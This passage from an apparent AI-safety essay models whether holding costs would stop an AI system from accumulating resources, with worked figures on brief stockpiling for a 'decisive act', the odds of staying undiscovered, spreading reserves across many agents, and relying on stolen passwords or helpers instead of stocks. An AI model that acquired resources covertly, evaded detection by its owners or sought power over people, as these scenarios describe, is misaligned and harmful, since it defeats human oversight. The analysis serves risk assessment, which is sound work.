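The best argument that holding costs would limit accumulation is that returns fall as holdings grow. Each further server needs another customer, and each further solar panel goes on a worse site. But if returns fall slowly, the limit is very loose. Suppose a panel costs $120 a year to keep, including interest on its price, and the thousandth panel brings in $200 a year. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in the number of panels cuts the income from the next one by a fifth. The owner then stops at about 195,000 panels. Halving the yearly cost to $60 raises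 the limit to about 250 million panels, which is nearly 1,300 times as many. Under the square-root rule, halving the cost would multiply the limit by only 1.4.

Growth in such resources depends mainly on how quickly customers, sites or legal permissions run out. Holding costs only determine the point at which growth stops as these become scarcer, so they do little to weaken this part of the argument. They do imply that growth would require paying customers or productive sites, which are harder to hide than a file on a disk.

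### A single decisive act

A system might need a large stock only briefly, for a single task. Holding costs build up with time, so a yearly cost of 100 percent of the stock's value comes to only 3 percent over 11 days. If success at the task is worth enough, no realistic storage charge would prevent the system from stockpiling.

The hard part is assembling the stock. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 machines at once, and owners discover and take back 1 percent of the system's machines each day. A system that gains 10 machines a day approaches 1,000 but never gets there, because at that size it would lose 10 a day. One that gains 20 a day needs 69 days, and one that gains 100 a day needs 11. The risk of loss limits how many machines the system can hold, so it restrains even a system that doesn't care about expense. Gathering machines faster helps the system but is also easier to notice, as when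 the activity of OpenAI's agents knocked the company's software store offline.

Speed would also matter if the loss of one machine led defenders to all the others. At a 1 percent chance of discovery each day, a plan that takes 50 days to prepare has a 61 percent chance of staying secret, and one that takes 10 days has a 90 percent chance. As with the digital tools in Axelrod and Iliev's model, the risk of losing the stock is also a reason to act sooner.

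A decisive act may not require a huge stock. The newsvendor rule applies to a single act of uncertain difficulty, where the loss from falling short is the value of success. If the act is expected to need 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and each missing unit is a million times worse than each extra one, the best stock is 195 units. It would be much larger if the system had little idea how much resistance to expect.

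Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power predicts behavior better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Such agents are also the most likely to find a brief, risky accumulation worthwhile. Holding costs are therefore a poor safeguard against the systems for which the original argument is strongest, though they may restrain many weaker ones.

### Finite limits and dangerous ones

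A finite stock can still be large enough to do great harm. Under the square-root rule, a system that spends 10,000 times as much keeps 100 times as much cash. None of the models relates the size of a stock to the damage its owner could do with it, so they can't show that an AI system would stop accumulating resources before it had enough to do great harm.

Even when holding costs keep each AI system's reserve small, many systems can together hold a large sum, and they might act together. The saver who spent $12,000 a year in the cash example held $490 on average. If 100 agents divided the same spending equally, each would hold $49 on average, for a total of $4,900. In general, dividing a fixed amount of spending equally among n agents who keep separate wallets multiplies their total cash by √n.

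Thorstad points out that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity, and that the second needs its own argument. When resources are free to keep and always useful, that argument seems unnecessary, because the system takes everything it can. When resources cost something to keep, both those who expect a catastrophe and those who rely on holding costs for safety have to estimate how much the system would hold and how much would be dangerous. An estimate based on today's costs may not stay accurate, especially for the resources in the lower rows of the table.

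### Access instead of a stock

A system that can get what it needs at short notice has little reason to store it. It might rely on a stolen password, a public website that hosts the model's weights, or people who do what it asks. Under the square-root rule, the stock shrinks to zero as the fixed cost of restocking does, even if the holder uses just as much. Counting only such a system's money and machines would therefore understate the resources it can use.

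Turner and colleagues' definition of power fits this case well because it measures what an agent could do next, not what it has stored. High holding costs could even lead a system to store less and rely more on access to resources, as birds that hide food carry less fat.

The largest drawback of access is that someone else can end it, as when an owner cancels a password. People who help a system can change their minds, and keeping their goodwill may take continual effort. A system that depends on suppliers also has a reason to keep them in business. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser expected trade and cooperation to restrain powerful AI systems in this way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who discuss these earlier critics, accept that an agent would trade with humans, but only while it gains more from trade than it would from force.

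Holding costs can make buying a little more attractive than taking over. An agent that takes over a power station has to run, repair and defend it, while one that buys electricity leaves those costs to the owner. But buying would save little for an agent that could do this work more cheaply than people can, without much risk of losing the station.
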